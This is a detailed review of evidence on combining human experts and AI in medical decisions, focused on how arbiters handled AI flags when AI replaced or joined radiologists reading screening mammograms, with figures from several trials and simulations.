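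Pooling can even make up for a lack of specialists. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that combining radiologists' independent decisions about mammograms, for instance by recalling a woman if enough of them would have recalled her, detected more cancers than single radiologists did. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists on online cases in the specialists' own field. A hospital without a top expert might therefore get a similar benefit from several ordinary doctors who answer independently.

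The members' errors must also differ, which gives an AI an advantage over a second human. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five image-recognition networks labeled everyday things, such as bears and ovens, in 4,800 distorted pictures. The estimated correlation in confidence from picture to picture was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

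As a result, a person paired with a network could do better than two people or two networks, even if one member of the mixed pair was somewhat less accurate. But the gap in accuracy had to stay within a fairly narrow range. This suggests that in double reading, an AI slightly worse than a top expert could be a more useful second reader for her than another top expert. The finding comes from images of things like bears and ovens, though, and may not hold for mammograms. The endoscopy figures show that medical errors can overlap considerably.

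*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 2,133 written cases. Five language models combined did better than 85% of the doctors, yet adding a single doctor's opinion still improved the result. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind today's, so a current model would probably leave doctors fewer mistakes to correct. Pooling opinions is also easier in this task than in screening. Two readers who both get a yes-or-no question wrong always agree, whereas two people who misdiagnose a written case can name different diseases, which reveals that something is wrong.

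Campagner and colleagues worked out exactly when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Suppose the arbiter leaves agreed verdicts alone. Each time she sides with the AI against the expert, she gains a correct verdict if the AI is right and loses one if it is wrong. She therefore improves on the expert only if the AI is right in more than half of the cases where she sides with it. Likewise, she improves on the AI only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases where she sides with the expert. In the example with 164 disagreements, if she sided with the AI in 60 and it was right in 45 of those, she would gain 45 correct verdicts and lose 15, raising overall accuracy from 92% to 95%.

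To do that, she has to recognise the kinds of case on which the AI tends to be right when the expert disagrees. She can't rely on following whichever of them is more confident, because that can fail even when both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 80% of the cases to which each gives an 80% chance of disease turn out to have it. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They showed that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a verdict will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two judges, unless it practically always follows the same one.

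Calibration describes a judge's record over all cases, and that record may not hold for the cases where another judge disagrees. Suppose an AI is 95% sure about each of 100 scans and is right on 95 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the expert disagrees with it on exactly the five it got wrong, the AI is wrong in every disagreement, despite being 95% sure each time.

The theorem has one exception, which is that a calibrated judge who is completely certain is always safe to follow. A hospital could therefore let the AI decide and have the expert overrule only its obvious errors, or the other way round. Any more ambitious rule requires either independent errors, which a hospital can't count on, or a record of how the expert and the AI have done on the same cases.

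### What human–AI pairs have achieved in experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was for some time the main summary of the evidence. It pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

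The average combined two opposite results. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. When the people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, participants identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The AI was also 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but participants were only 55% accurate, and the two together reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, it makes sense to give the final decision to a top expert, but perhaps not to a typical specialist.

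Newer experiments only partly support this. The same three researchers now run *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. Its October 2026 release covered 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two (by 0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. In 2024, people who were better than the AI had clearly gained from working with it, but the new release showed no clear gain. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and few of the studies resemble a radiologist reading scans, so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on either result.

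The seven clinical studies are more relevant to the question, and their results look more like the 2024 pattern. In three of them, the clinicians were initially more accurate than the AI, and their final decisions were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI's, by 1.5 to 9 percentage points. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and their final decisions.

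In the study on bowel lesions, the endoscopists' final decisions were right in 69% of their disagreements with the AI, compared with the 58% they would have got by never changing their minds. In another study, clinicians used endoscopy videos to judge the risk of bleeding. The AI was right in 68% of the disagreements, but the clinicians' final decisions were right in only 52%, so they would have done better by always following the AI. That AI was simulated, as were those in four of the other studies, so the researchers had largely decided in advance where these AIs would go wrong.

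### Learning to defer

All of these methods need both judges to read every case, which is expensive if one of them is a top expert. Learning to defer trains a system to decide, before the expert has looked, whether to let the AI answer or to pass the case on. The two can't disagree, because only one of them gives a verdict. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, set out the standard objective, which amounts to making this sum as small as possible:

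P(AI answers and is wrong) + P(expert answers and is wrong) + δ × P(expert answers)

Here δ is the penalty for using the expert's time, on a scale where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. The ideal system would send a case to the expert whenever her chance of error on similar cases, plus δ, was lower than the AI's. To do this, the system has to learn which kinds of cases she judges better than the AI. It needs cases with both her verdict and a trustworthy right answer, because her overall accuracy of 92% doesn't show how her accuracy varies from one kind of case to another.

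A rare expert can't supply many of these. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the expert is right 92% of the time, and their errors are independent, both must read about 3,200 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the expert is better at all. Finding out which kinds of case she is better at means dividing those cases by kind. The differences within each kind may be larger and so easier to detect, but finding out who is better at collarbone fractures, for example, would still require many cases of collarbone fracture.

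At least a hospital doesn't have to start again whenever it upgrades its AI. The new version can read the old scans, and the expert's recorded verdicts on them are as good as before.

An early medical system of this kind was CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Since then, researchers have often simulated the human readers because so few collections of scans include readings by real people. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, September 2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, with and without an AI's help. It compared classic deferral with a version that had a third option, passing the case to a human along with the AI's suggestions.

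| X-ray collection | Best of AI, readers and AI-guided readers | Classic deferral | Deferral with optional guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR (real readers) | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert (partly simulated) | 91.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On the real readings, classic deferral did no better than the AI alone (92.0%) and about as well as the radiologists alone (91.9%). Optional guidance raised accuracy to 97.5%, with humans handling 38% of cases. Sun and colleagues had to simulate the AI and the guided readers on the two larger collections, so the gains there partly reflect how they set up the simulation.

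The 97.5% is impressive but a little puzzling. The system had no information from the image and knew only which of 14 conditions the question was about. In effect, it learned a list that assigned each condition to the AI, the radiologists, or the radiologists with AI advice. A hospital could use such a list on paper. Classic deferral could have learned a list too, but it gained nothing. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small training set. The size of that set is also a reason to want the better result repeated on more X-rays.

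The test provides no evidence about top experts. Each of the ten radiologists had read too few of the X-rays to train a system on, so Sun and colleagues merged them all into one average reader. This would have hidden the advantage of any radiologist who was much better than the AI.

Even with unlimited data, deferral wastes information when the expert and the AI have different information. Pugnana and colleagues give an example with four equally likely answers. The AI has the patient's vital signs, which narrow the answer to two possibilities, and the expert hears the patient's history, which narrows it to a different two. Each has to guess between two answers, so each is right half the time, and so is any system that chooses which of them to follow. Only one answer fits both the vital signs and the history. They therefore propose asking the expert for what she knows and giving it to a second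 model. For the London arbiters, that information would have been the earlier mammograms.

Hospitals also have more than one expert, and the experts aren't equally good. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a glaucoma screening system that decides whether to send a retinal photograph to an expert, and to which of 12. On 899 test images, accuracy rose from 75.5% for the AI alone to 96.0% for the system, which sent 44% of cases to an expert. False alarms fell from about 211 to 21. But the system missed 15 of the 133 glaucoma cases, while the AI alone missed nine, so a clinic concerned mostly with missed disease might not want it.

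Without constraints, a system like this tends to send too many cases to one expert. One earlier method that Zhan tested sent 88% of the deferred cases to a single person. Zhan added penalties for such concentration, which cut the busiest expert's share to 25%. But if a hospital has one top expert, every case sent elsewhere to save her time goes to someone less accurate.

The shortage of expert readings also limited Zhan's test. One of the three image collections had no expert diagnoses, so Zhan used pseudo-labels, estimates of what the experts would have said. The system passed on 80% of the images in that collection. Its apparent success there depends on the assumption that real experts would have given the estimated diagnoses.

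## Arbitration replayed on archived mammograms

Screening archives also lack some of the expert opinions researchers need. They record what two readers decided about each mammogram, what the arbiter decided if there was one, and whether the woman later developed cancer. Researchers can run a new AI system on the old images and count how often it disagrees with the first reader. But if both readers cleared a woman in 2016 and an AI flags her images today, the archive contains no arbiter's decision about her. To estimate what the AI would have changed, researchers must either assume a decision or ask arbiters to look at the old images.

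### Simulated arbiters

The easiest assumption is that the arbiter would have agreed with the second reader. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) made this assumption in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a study of 275,900 mammograms from Britain and Hungary. They replaced the second reader with an AI. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, they used the arbiter's recorded decision, or the second reader's verdict if there was none.

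This biases the simulation against the AI. Disagreements between the two human readers had gone to arbitration, so where no arbitration was on record, the readers had agreed and the stand-in arbiter always decided against the AI. The AI therefore couldn't add any cancer that both humans had missed. Unsurprisingly, the simulated programme found slightly fewer cancers than the real one, 9.72 per 1,000 screens against 10.12, according to a review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. The review also lists a Munich simulation with the opposite assumption. It had no arbiter and recalled every woman whom either the radiologist or the AI flagged, a quarter of those screened.

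In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) ran Lunit's program on 249,402 mammograms from Southern Denmark that two radiologists had read independently. For disagreements that no arbiter had seen, they took a middle approach, simulating an arbiter who was right about as often as the region's real arbiters had been.

The result depended on which reader the AI replaced. The real programme had found 6.03 cancers per 1,000 screens. The simulated programme found 6.09 when the AI replaced the first reader and 5.91 when it replaced the second. Second readers in the region were more experienced and more accurate, so replacing them meant finding fewer cancers. The two arrangements differed by about 45 cancers, although the AI and its operating point were the same in both. A service that has a top expert among its readers should therefore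 be careful about which reader the AI replaces.

The simulated arbiter was probably more accurate than a real one would be, though. Real arbiters achieved their accuracy on cases where at least one radiologist had seen something suspicious, and they may well be less accurate on women whom only the AI flags.

In Western Australia, Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell made the uncertainty itself the subject of *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2025). Out of 108,970 screens, 20,120 had a disagreement between radiologist and AI that no arbiter had ever settled. They assigned recall decisions to these at random in 1,000 simulations, varying how good the imaginary arbiter was. An earlier analysis of the same number of screens from the same programme had let the second reader decide, as Sharma and colleagues did. Together they show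 how much the assumption matters:

| Who settles the disagreements | Cancers found per 1,000 screens | Cancers found in 108,970 screens |
|---|---|---|
| Real programme, without AI | 6.97 | 760 |
| AI replaces a reader, second reader's verdict stands in for the arbiter | 6.37 | 694 |
| AI replaces a reader, arbiter recalls every woman with cancer | 7.30 | 795 |

Replacing a radiologist with AI either loses 66 cancers or gains 35, depending on a person who doesn't exist. (The two analyses may have used different operating points, which could account for part of the gap.)

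Marinovich and colleagues also calculated how good the arbiter would have to be in the unsettled cases, which included both cancers the programme had found at screening and interval cancers. For the AI arrangement to outperform the real programme with more than 95% probability, an arbiter who recalled every woman with a screen-detected cancer would also have to recall at least 63% of those with interval cancers. An arbiter who recalled only 80% of the women with screen-detected cancers would have to recall at least 91% of those with interval cancers. The programme's overall recall rate would rise if the arbiter recalled more than 6.5% of the healthy women.

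The British study of Google's system, which also compared the AI with first readers, stopped before arbitration and so did not have to invent an arbiter's decisions. Kelly and colleagues used the records of 115,973 women from five screening services and replaced the second reader with the AI. The first reader, the AI or both flagged 17.7% more cancers than the two human readers had, or 20.2% more if only disagreements went to arbitration. The new arrangement flagged 231 cancers that double reading had missed, but missed 40 that double reading had flagged. These figures count cancers that a reader or the AI flagged, which would all be found only if arbiters accepted every correct flag.

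### Real arbiters, old mammograms

Warren and colleagues tested that with real people. They used mammograms from 25,000 women at each of two London centres that had also contributed to the five-service study, and the same version of Google's system. The AI could not process the mammograms of 8.7% of the women, mostly because they had implants or more or fewer than the standard four images. After a few more exclusions, 45,602 women remained.

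Every woman appeared in both arms of the study. In the human arm, the researchers used the recorded verdicts of her two original readers. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's verdict and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. They then applied each centre's arbitration rule (only disagreements at centre 1, every recall at centre 2).

This produced 8,732 arbitrations, which 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers carried out in pairs. They worked through batches of ten that mixed cases from both arms. The researchers had the pairs repeat the human arm's arbitrations rather than reusing the original decisions, so that any effect of working in a study rather than a clinic would apply to both arms. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The readers' training consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 example cases with the correct answers.

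After arbitration, the two arms had almost the same accuracy. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with two human readers, counting all cancers diagnosed within 39 months. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% with two readers. The study aimed to show that AI was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure, and it did so comfortably. Five points is a generous margin for specificity because it would have allowed about 2,200 extra false alarms. Warren and colleagues accept that they could have set a tighter one.

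So a screening service could replace its second reader with this AI and expect about the same results. But the AI had flagged many more future cancers than the second readers, and the final figures hardly reflect this. The table shows the share of women with each kind of cancer who were marked for recall before and after arbitration.

| | Women | Two readers, before | Two readers, after | Reader and AI, before | Reader and AI, after |
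|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

In numbers of women, at least one reader had flagged 473 of the 723 cancers in the AI arm before arbitration, 70 more than in the human arm. That 17% gain is almost exactly what the five-service study had calculated. After arbitration, 356 cancers were still flagged in the AI arm, nine more than in the human arm, and the gain had shrunk to less than 3%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

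The London arbitration process recalled 12 (27%) of the 44 women with interval cancers whom the first reader or the AI had flagged. Marinovich and colleagues had put the minimum that the Western Australian programme would have needed at 63%. The comparison is rough because the two AI systems and programmes differ, but the shortfall is large.

The arbiters judged the AI's flags better for cancers that the original programme had detected than for cancers found later. Based on the published percentages, the AI flagged about 332 of the 352 cancers that the programme detected, and the arbiters dismissed only 13 of those. The AI also flagged about 105 women with interval or next-round cancers, and the arbiters dismissed 80 of them (76%), close to the 74% of flags they dismissed on healthy women. So for cancers that nobody had found at the time, the arbiters seem to have been no better than chance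 at telling the AI's correct flags from its false ones.

### The 93 dismissed cancers

In total, the arbiters dismissed 93 women whom the AI had correctly flagged: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. It would be wrong to count all of these as mistakes by the arbiters. Specialists outside the study had marked where each tumour was, or where it later appeared, and Warren and colleagues could compare those locations with the AI's boxes for 84 of the women:

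- In 36, the AI had marked the wrong place.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other area.
- In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one cancer correctly and missed another.

That leaves 48 women for whom the arbiters had a box around a real tumour and decided that it wasn't worth a recall.

The same arbiters correctly overruled the AI 2,307 times when it had flagged a healthy woman. If they had accepted every flag, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each of the 93 cancers, or 48 for each cancer that the AI had located correctly. The programme's ordinary recalls produce about four false alarms per cancer. The arbiters were therefore right to be strict, though a better arbiter would have chosen more accurately which flags to reject.

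The arbiters also dismissed many cancers that humans had flagged, so their attitude to AI probably doesn't fully explain the dismissals. In the human arm, at least one reader had flagged 51 women with interval or next-round cancers, and 21 of them (41%) were still marked for recall after arbitration. In the AI arm, it was 31 of 124 (25%). *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a Norwegian study of 487,118 screens without AI, also found that consensus meetings dismissed many such cancers. At least one reader had flagged 176 of the 911 women who went on to have interval cancers, and the meetings had dismissed 117 of the 176.

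If arbitration had kept 41% of the future cancers flagged in the AI arm, about 51 women would have been recalled instead of 31. So the way arbiters treated AI flags may account for around 20 of the lost cancers. That estimate could be too high, because a tumour that only the AI flagged is probably fainter than one that a radiologist noticed. Most of the loss seems to come from the ordinary difficulty of recognising a cancer years before it becomes obvious.

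Several things could explain the remainder.

**Earlier images.** Among the 93 dismissed women, 75% had earlier mammograms, which only the arbiters could use, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. An area that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, so an arbiter has a good reason to dismiss it, although a slow-growing cancer can look much the same. Kelly and colleagues' results also suggest that earlier images are valuable. On women's first screens, where nobody had any, the AI would have recalled 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for first readers, while catching slightly more cancers. On later screens, it would have recalled more women than the humans did. But when the London arbiters had earlier images, they said the images changed their decision only slightly more often in the dismissed cancers (66%) than in AI-arm cases generally (60%).

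**Extra marks.** The AI drew an average of 1.27 false boxes per woman in the 93 cases, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. An arbiter who sees that two boxes are wrong may stop taking the third seriously. The comparison is partly circular because the 93 include 36 women for whom the AI marked the wrong place, so each of them has at least one false box by definition. Extra marks also can't explain the 24 cases in which the AI marked only the cancer.

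The arbiters saw the AI's boxes without scores. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence score for each box, so that arbiters can give more weight to flags with higher scores. This would help only if, among the disputed cases, correct flags tended to have higher scores than false ones. Warren and colleagues did not report whether they did.

In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 readers who responded said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications (specks of calcium that are usually benign), and twelve said it was unreliable when earlier images were available. The arbiters were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the dismissed cancers, compared with 48% of arbitrated cases overall. But they gave that rating while deciding the case, so it may only reflect their disagreement with the AI. Their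 general scepticism was also reasonable, because 93% of the cases they arbitrated involved healthy women.

### When the second reader doesn't know it was an AI

A smaller French experiment provides better evidence about distrust because it sometimes concealed whether the first reader was human or AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then each saw the boxes and made a final decision on all 220 cases. The researchers randomized whether the first reader was human or AI, and whether the second reader was told which.

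The second readers dismissed 13 correct flags, all of them from the AI. In seven of these cases they had been told that the first reader was an AI, and in the other six they had not, so there is no sign that the label caused the dismissals. The boxes looked the same whoever had drawn them, but the AI may have flagged fainter tumours, and its many false alarms may have distracted the readers from its correct flags.

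Knowing who the first reader was did help second readers, who corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI, mostly because second readers were better at rejecting the AI's false alarms.

Overall, however, starting with the AI made the results worse. When the AI read first, final sensitivity was 85.2% and specificity was 79.5%, compared with 90.7% and 83.6% when a radiologist read first. The second readers were making up for a weak first reader, as the AI alone had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the radiologists who read first.

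One of those radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.1% and a specificity of 90.8%, compared with 83.6% and 71.5% for the AI. On this test at least, that person qualified as a top expert. But that radiologist served only as a first reader, and four colleagues made the final decisions. None of the readers had the women's earlier mammograms, and more than a third of the women had cancer, which gave the readers reason to be more alert than they would be in a clinic.

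Warren and colleagues mention one other small reader study of arbitration with AI, which used 278 cases. They consider it a poor guide to British practice because cancers were over-represented, the readers also had ultrasound images, and the arbitration rules differed.

### Would a top expert have kept more of them?

The London study can't answer this because it did not measure whether any arbiter was more accurate than the AI. It recorded their years of experience and how many mammograms they read annually, which ranged from 2,300 to 15,000. The 22 arbiters were unlikely to be equally good, but the published results combine them.

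The design also makes it hard to compare arbiters afterwards. Each arbitration produced one joint decision from one pair, so no two pairs can be compared on the same case in the same arm. If one member of a pair believed the AI and the other talked them out of it, the record contains only the dismissal. Each of the 93 dismissals involved two people, so the average reader took part in about eight, and a ranking based on so few cases would mostly reflect luck.

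Warren and colleagues' data fit two possibilities. The 48 correctly marked tumours may have been too faint for any human to recognise, in which case a hospital would gain nothing by finding better arbiters and should consider other tests for women with high scores. Or perhaps a few specialists could have recognised many of them, in which case the hospital would do best to send those specialists all the AI-only flags.

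A fairly modest experiment could distinguish between them. Researchers would first measure each arbiter and the AI on a separate set of mammograms, to establish who counts as a top expert. Several arbiters would then independently judge the roughly 105 future cancers that the AI flagged, mixed with a few hundred of its false positives. An arbiter who recalled half of those cancers would stand out from colleagues who recalled a quarter, provided she didn't also recall half of the healthy women. The images, outcomes and AI verdicts already exist, so the experiment would mainly require the arbiters' time.

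### What the extra arbitrations cost

Arbiters' time is already scarce, and AI increases the demand for it. At centre 1, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. At centre 2, the number rose only from 2,558 to 3,125, because the centre already arbitrated every recall and many of the women the AI flagged would have gone to arbitration anyway. Kelly and colleagues calculated that arbitrations would rise by 60.3% across the five services.

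The AI still saves time overall, because it removes one reading for nearly every woman and adds an arbitration for only a few. Kelly and colleagues estimated that total reader time would fall by 32.1%, assuming an arbitration takes as long as five single readings. Warren and colleagues made the same assumption and reported savings of 36% and 44% at the two centres, but their published counts imply savings of about a third at both.

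An estimate of five readings may be too low. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), Hovda, Holen and Hofvind allowed one minute for a reading and five minutes for a consensus discussion among two or three radiologists, so a discussion takes as much radiologist time as 12.5 readings. They deliberately set their times high. The table shows the British savings under each assumption.

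| | Arbitrations with two readers | Arbitrations with AI | Time saved if one takes 5 readings | Time saved if one takes 12.5 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 | 33% | 13% |
| London centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 | 34% | 20% |
| Five UK services | 7,740 | 12,408 | 32% | 17% |

Even these figures don't distinguish one reader's time from another's. Some British services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, so the AI would save radiographers' time but take more of the arbiters'. If only top experts could arbitrate, all the extra arbitration would fall on the few people who are hardest to replace. Sossavi, Roy and Molière warn that replacing the second reader "may simply shift effort to arbitration".

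Tests on archived mammograms can also underestimate the increase in arbitrations. In the winter of 2023–24, Google's system read new mammograms at two London services without affecting anyone's care. Its operating point came from images taken around 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, engineers had to make the operating point stricter, which brought the system's rates down to 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray machines probably contributed to the high initial rates. A service that had planned its staffing from the archive would have had far more arbitrations than it expected.

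Hovda and colleagues compared the time Norway's breast radiologists spend reading screening mammograms with the time they spend on other work. Reading took the equivalent of 6.5 full-time radiologists in 2024, out of 70.7 positions at the breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 positions. If the share of women discussed at consensus meetings rose from 7.2% to 10%, the extra meetings would use 1.2 of the positions saved. An increase in recalls is the larger risk, because each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would require 4.6 more positions, which is more than the AI would save. Strict arbiters prevent such an increase, so a service that asked them to accept more AI-only flags would lose some of the time that the AI had saved.

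AI could also help arbiters dismiss false alarms. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021) simulated this with 2,257 German women whom a consensus conference had recalled. They applied an AI system's scores to the exact areas that had worried the radiologists and calculated the effect of dropping every area with no score. This would have prevented 30.1% of the false alarms, sparing about 600 women, but it would also have dismissed 17 of the 295 cancers that the conference had caught. The trade-off was much better for masses (solid lumps), where sensitivity fell only from 98.5% to 97.1%.

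That AI was several generations older than today's systems, and a current one might well miss fewer cancers. The simulation also assumed that the radiologists would follow the AI every time. The London arbiters, who were free to disagree, recalled only 817 of the 3,124 healthy women whom the AI had flagged. Since they often overruled its false flags, they may also have recalled some women with cancer whom it would have cleared.

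## Trials and screening programmes in which AI flags went to human panels

When a panel recalls a woman because of an AI flag, she has further tests, and the hospital usually learns within weeks whether the AI was right. If the panel dismisses the flag, she is not tested, so researchers are no better off than with an archive and must wait to see whether she develops cancer. Live trials therefore provide good evidence about the flags that panels accepted but, until years later, almost none about the flags they rejected.

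### Who raised the flag in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD, run at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, is the most useful trial for studying disagreements because it recorded three separate verdicts on each woman's mammograms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* that two radiologists and Lunit's program read the mammograms of 55,581 women from April 2021 to June 2022 without seeing each other's verdicts. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the program's score and its outline of each suspicious area.

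The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had between 5 and 32 years of experience. Whoever was available did the reading and joined the discussions, so panel members were not chosen for their accuracy.

The trial found 269 cancers. At least one radiologist flagged 250 of them, and the AI flagged 246. The first radiologist or the AI flagged 261, so the hospital could have replaced the second radiologist with the AI and found 4% more cancers than with two radiologists. These figures reflect the panels' decisions, so they exclude any tumour that the AI flagged but the panel dismissed.

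In 2025, the same team published a second analysis in *Radiology*, which covered 54,991 of the women and sorted the panels' decisions by who or what had flagged each case. The panels discussed about 5,500 cases and recalled 1,348 women. The percentages below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and multiplying them gives the last column.

| Who flagged the case | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged cases |
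|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

In the top two rows, only one of the three readers was suspicious. Panels recalled women three times as often when that reader was a person as when it was the AI, so they were not simply counting votes. Women recalled after a person's flag were about a sixth as likely to be diagnosed with cancer as those recalled after an AI flag. Per flag, AI flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses from a third as many recalls.

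The 2.5% in the third row is probably right, though it looks like a misprint for 25%. That row covers only women whom the AI had not flagged, and the whole trial found just 23 cancers without an AI flag. For the rate to be 25%, panels could have recalled at most 92 women in that row, but the trial's other totals suggest that they recalled about 200 or more. So when both radiologists were suspicious and the AI was not, panels recalled more than half of the women, and about 39 out of 40 of those recalled did not have cancer. The panels seem to have given little weight to either the AI's flags or its normal verdicts.

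### Distrust or fainter tumours

Dembrower's team offered two explanations for the low recall rate after AI-only flags. Panels may take a flag from the AI less seriously than one from a colleague, or the AI may be flagging signs that are less obvious to people.

The voting pattern is the best evidence that the panels distrusted the AI's flags. The procedure may also have favoured human flags, because the radiologist who raised one could sit on the panel and argue for it, while nobody had a similar reason to defend the AI's.

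The 22% figure does not show how many cancers the panels missed, because it covers only the women they recalled. It would be high for any panel that recalled only the clearest cases. Suppose a panel reviewed 1,000 AI-only flags and recalled 46 women, ten of whom (22%) had cancer. The published percentages are consistent with those ten being the only cancers among the 1,000 flags, and also with the panel having missed another 20.

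Panels sometimes accepted borderline flags. The AI flagged any mammogram that scored above 53.4. AuntMinnie shows the images of a 49-year-old woman whose mammogram scored 54 and whom neither radiologist had flagged. The panel recalled her, and she had a 6 mm invasive cancer. Both radiologists also missed a 9 mm cancer in a 55-year-old woman whose mammogram scored 73. Her cancer had already spread to a lymph node.

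In March 2025, the team still planned to count the interval cancers among women whose flags the panels had dismissed. That count would show how many cancer diagnoses the dismissals had delayed, but not why the panels dismissed the flags. A panel can dismiss a real tumour because it distrusts the AI or because it can't see anything wrong. Separating these two reasons requires an experiment like the French one, which sometimes hid whether the marks came from an AI.

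Without waiting for that analysis, the hospital has replaced one of its two readers with Lunit's program, according to a company announcement reported by Imaging Technology News (2024). The panels now routinely review AI flags that no radiologist supports.

### A third reader in Germany

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial at six sites of one German screening unit. Two radiologists from a group of ten independently read each of 15,356 mammograms, and the AI software, Transpara, scored each one from 1 to 10. Any case that a radiologist flagged or that scored 10 went to a consensus conference of two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's result.

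The conferences found 115 cancers, ten of which only the AI had flagged. Adding the AI increased the cases they discussed from 1,403 to 2,264 and the women they recalled from 689 to 838. On average, there were 86 extra discussions and 14 needless recalls for each extra cancer found.

Lehnen and colleagues did not publish a breakdown like the one from Stockholm, but subtracting their totals from one another produces it:

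| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 7% |
| One or both radiologists, not the AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 3% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 | 33% |

The pattern is the same as in Stockholm, though less extreme. The conferences recalled women less than half as often after an AI-only flag as after a flag from radiologists alone, but the women recalled after an AI-only flag were twice as likely to have cancer. With only 10 and 13 cancers in the two groups, chance could account for much of the difference in cancer rates.

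Whether the conferences should have dismissed more of the radiologists' flags depends on the types of cancer involved as well as the number. The AI missed 13 cancers, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type that doesn't respond to hormone treatment. Of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged, nine were invasive cancers of a slower-growing, hormone-sensitive type, and one was an early cancer that had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Delaying the diagnosis of one of these ten would usually do less harm than missing a triple-negative tumour.

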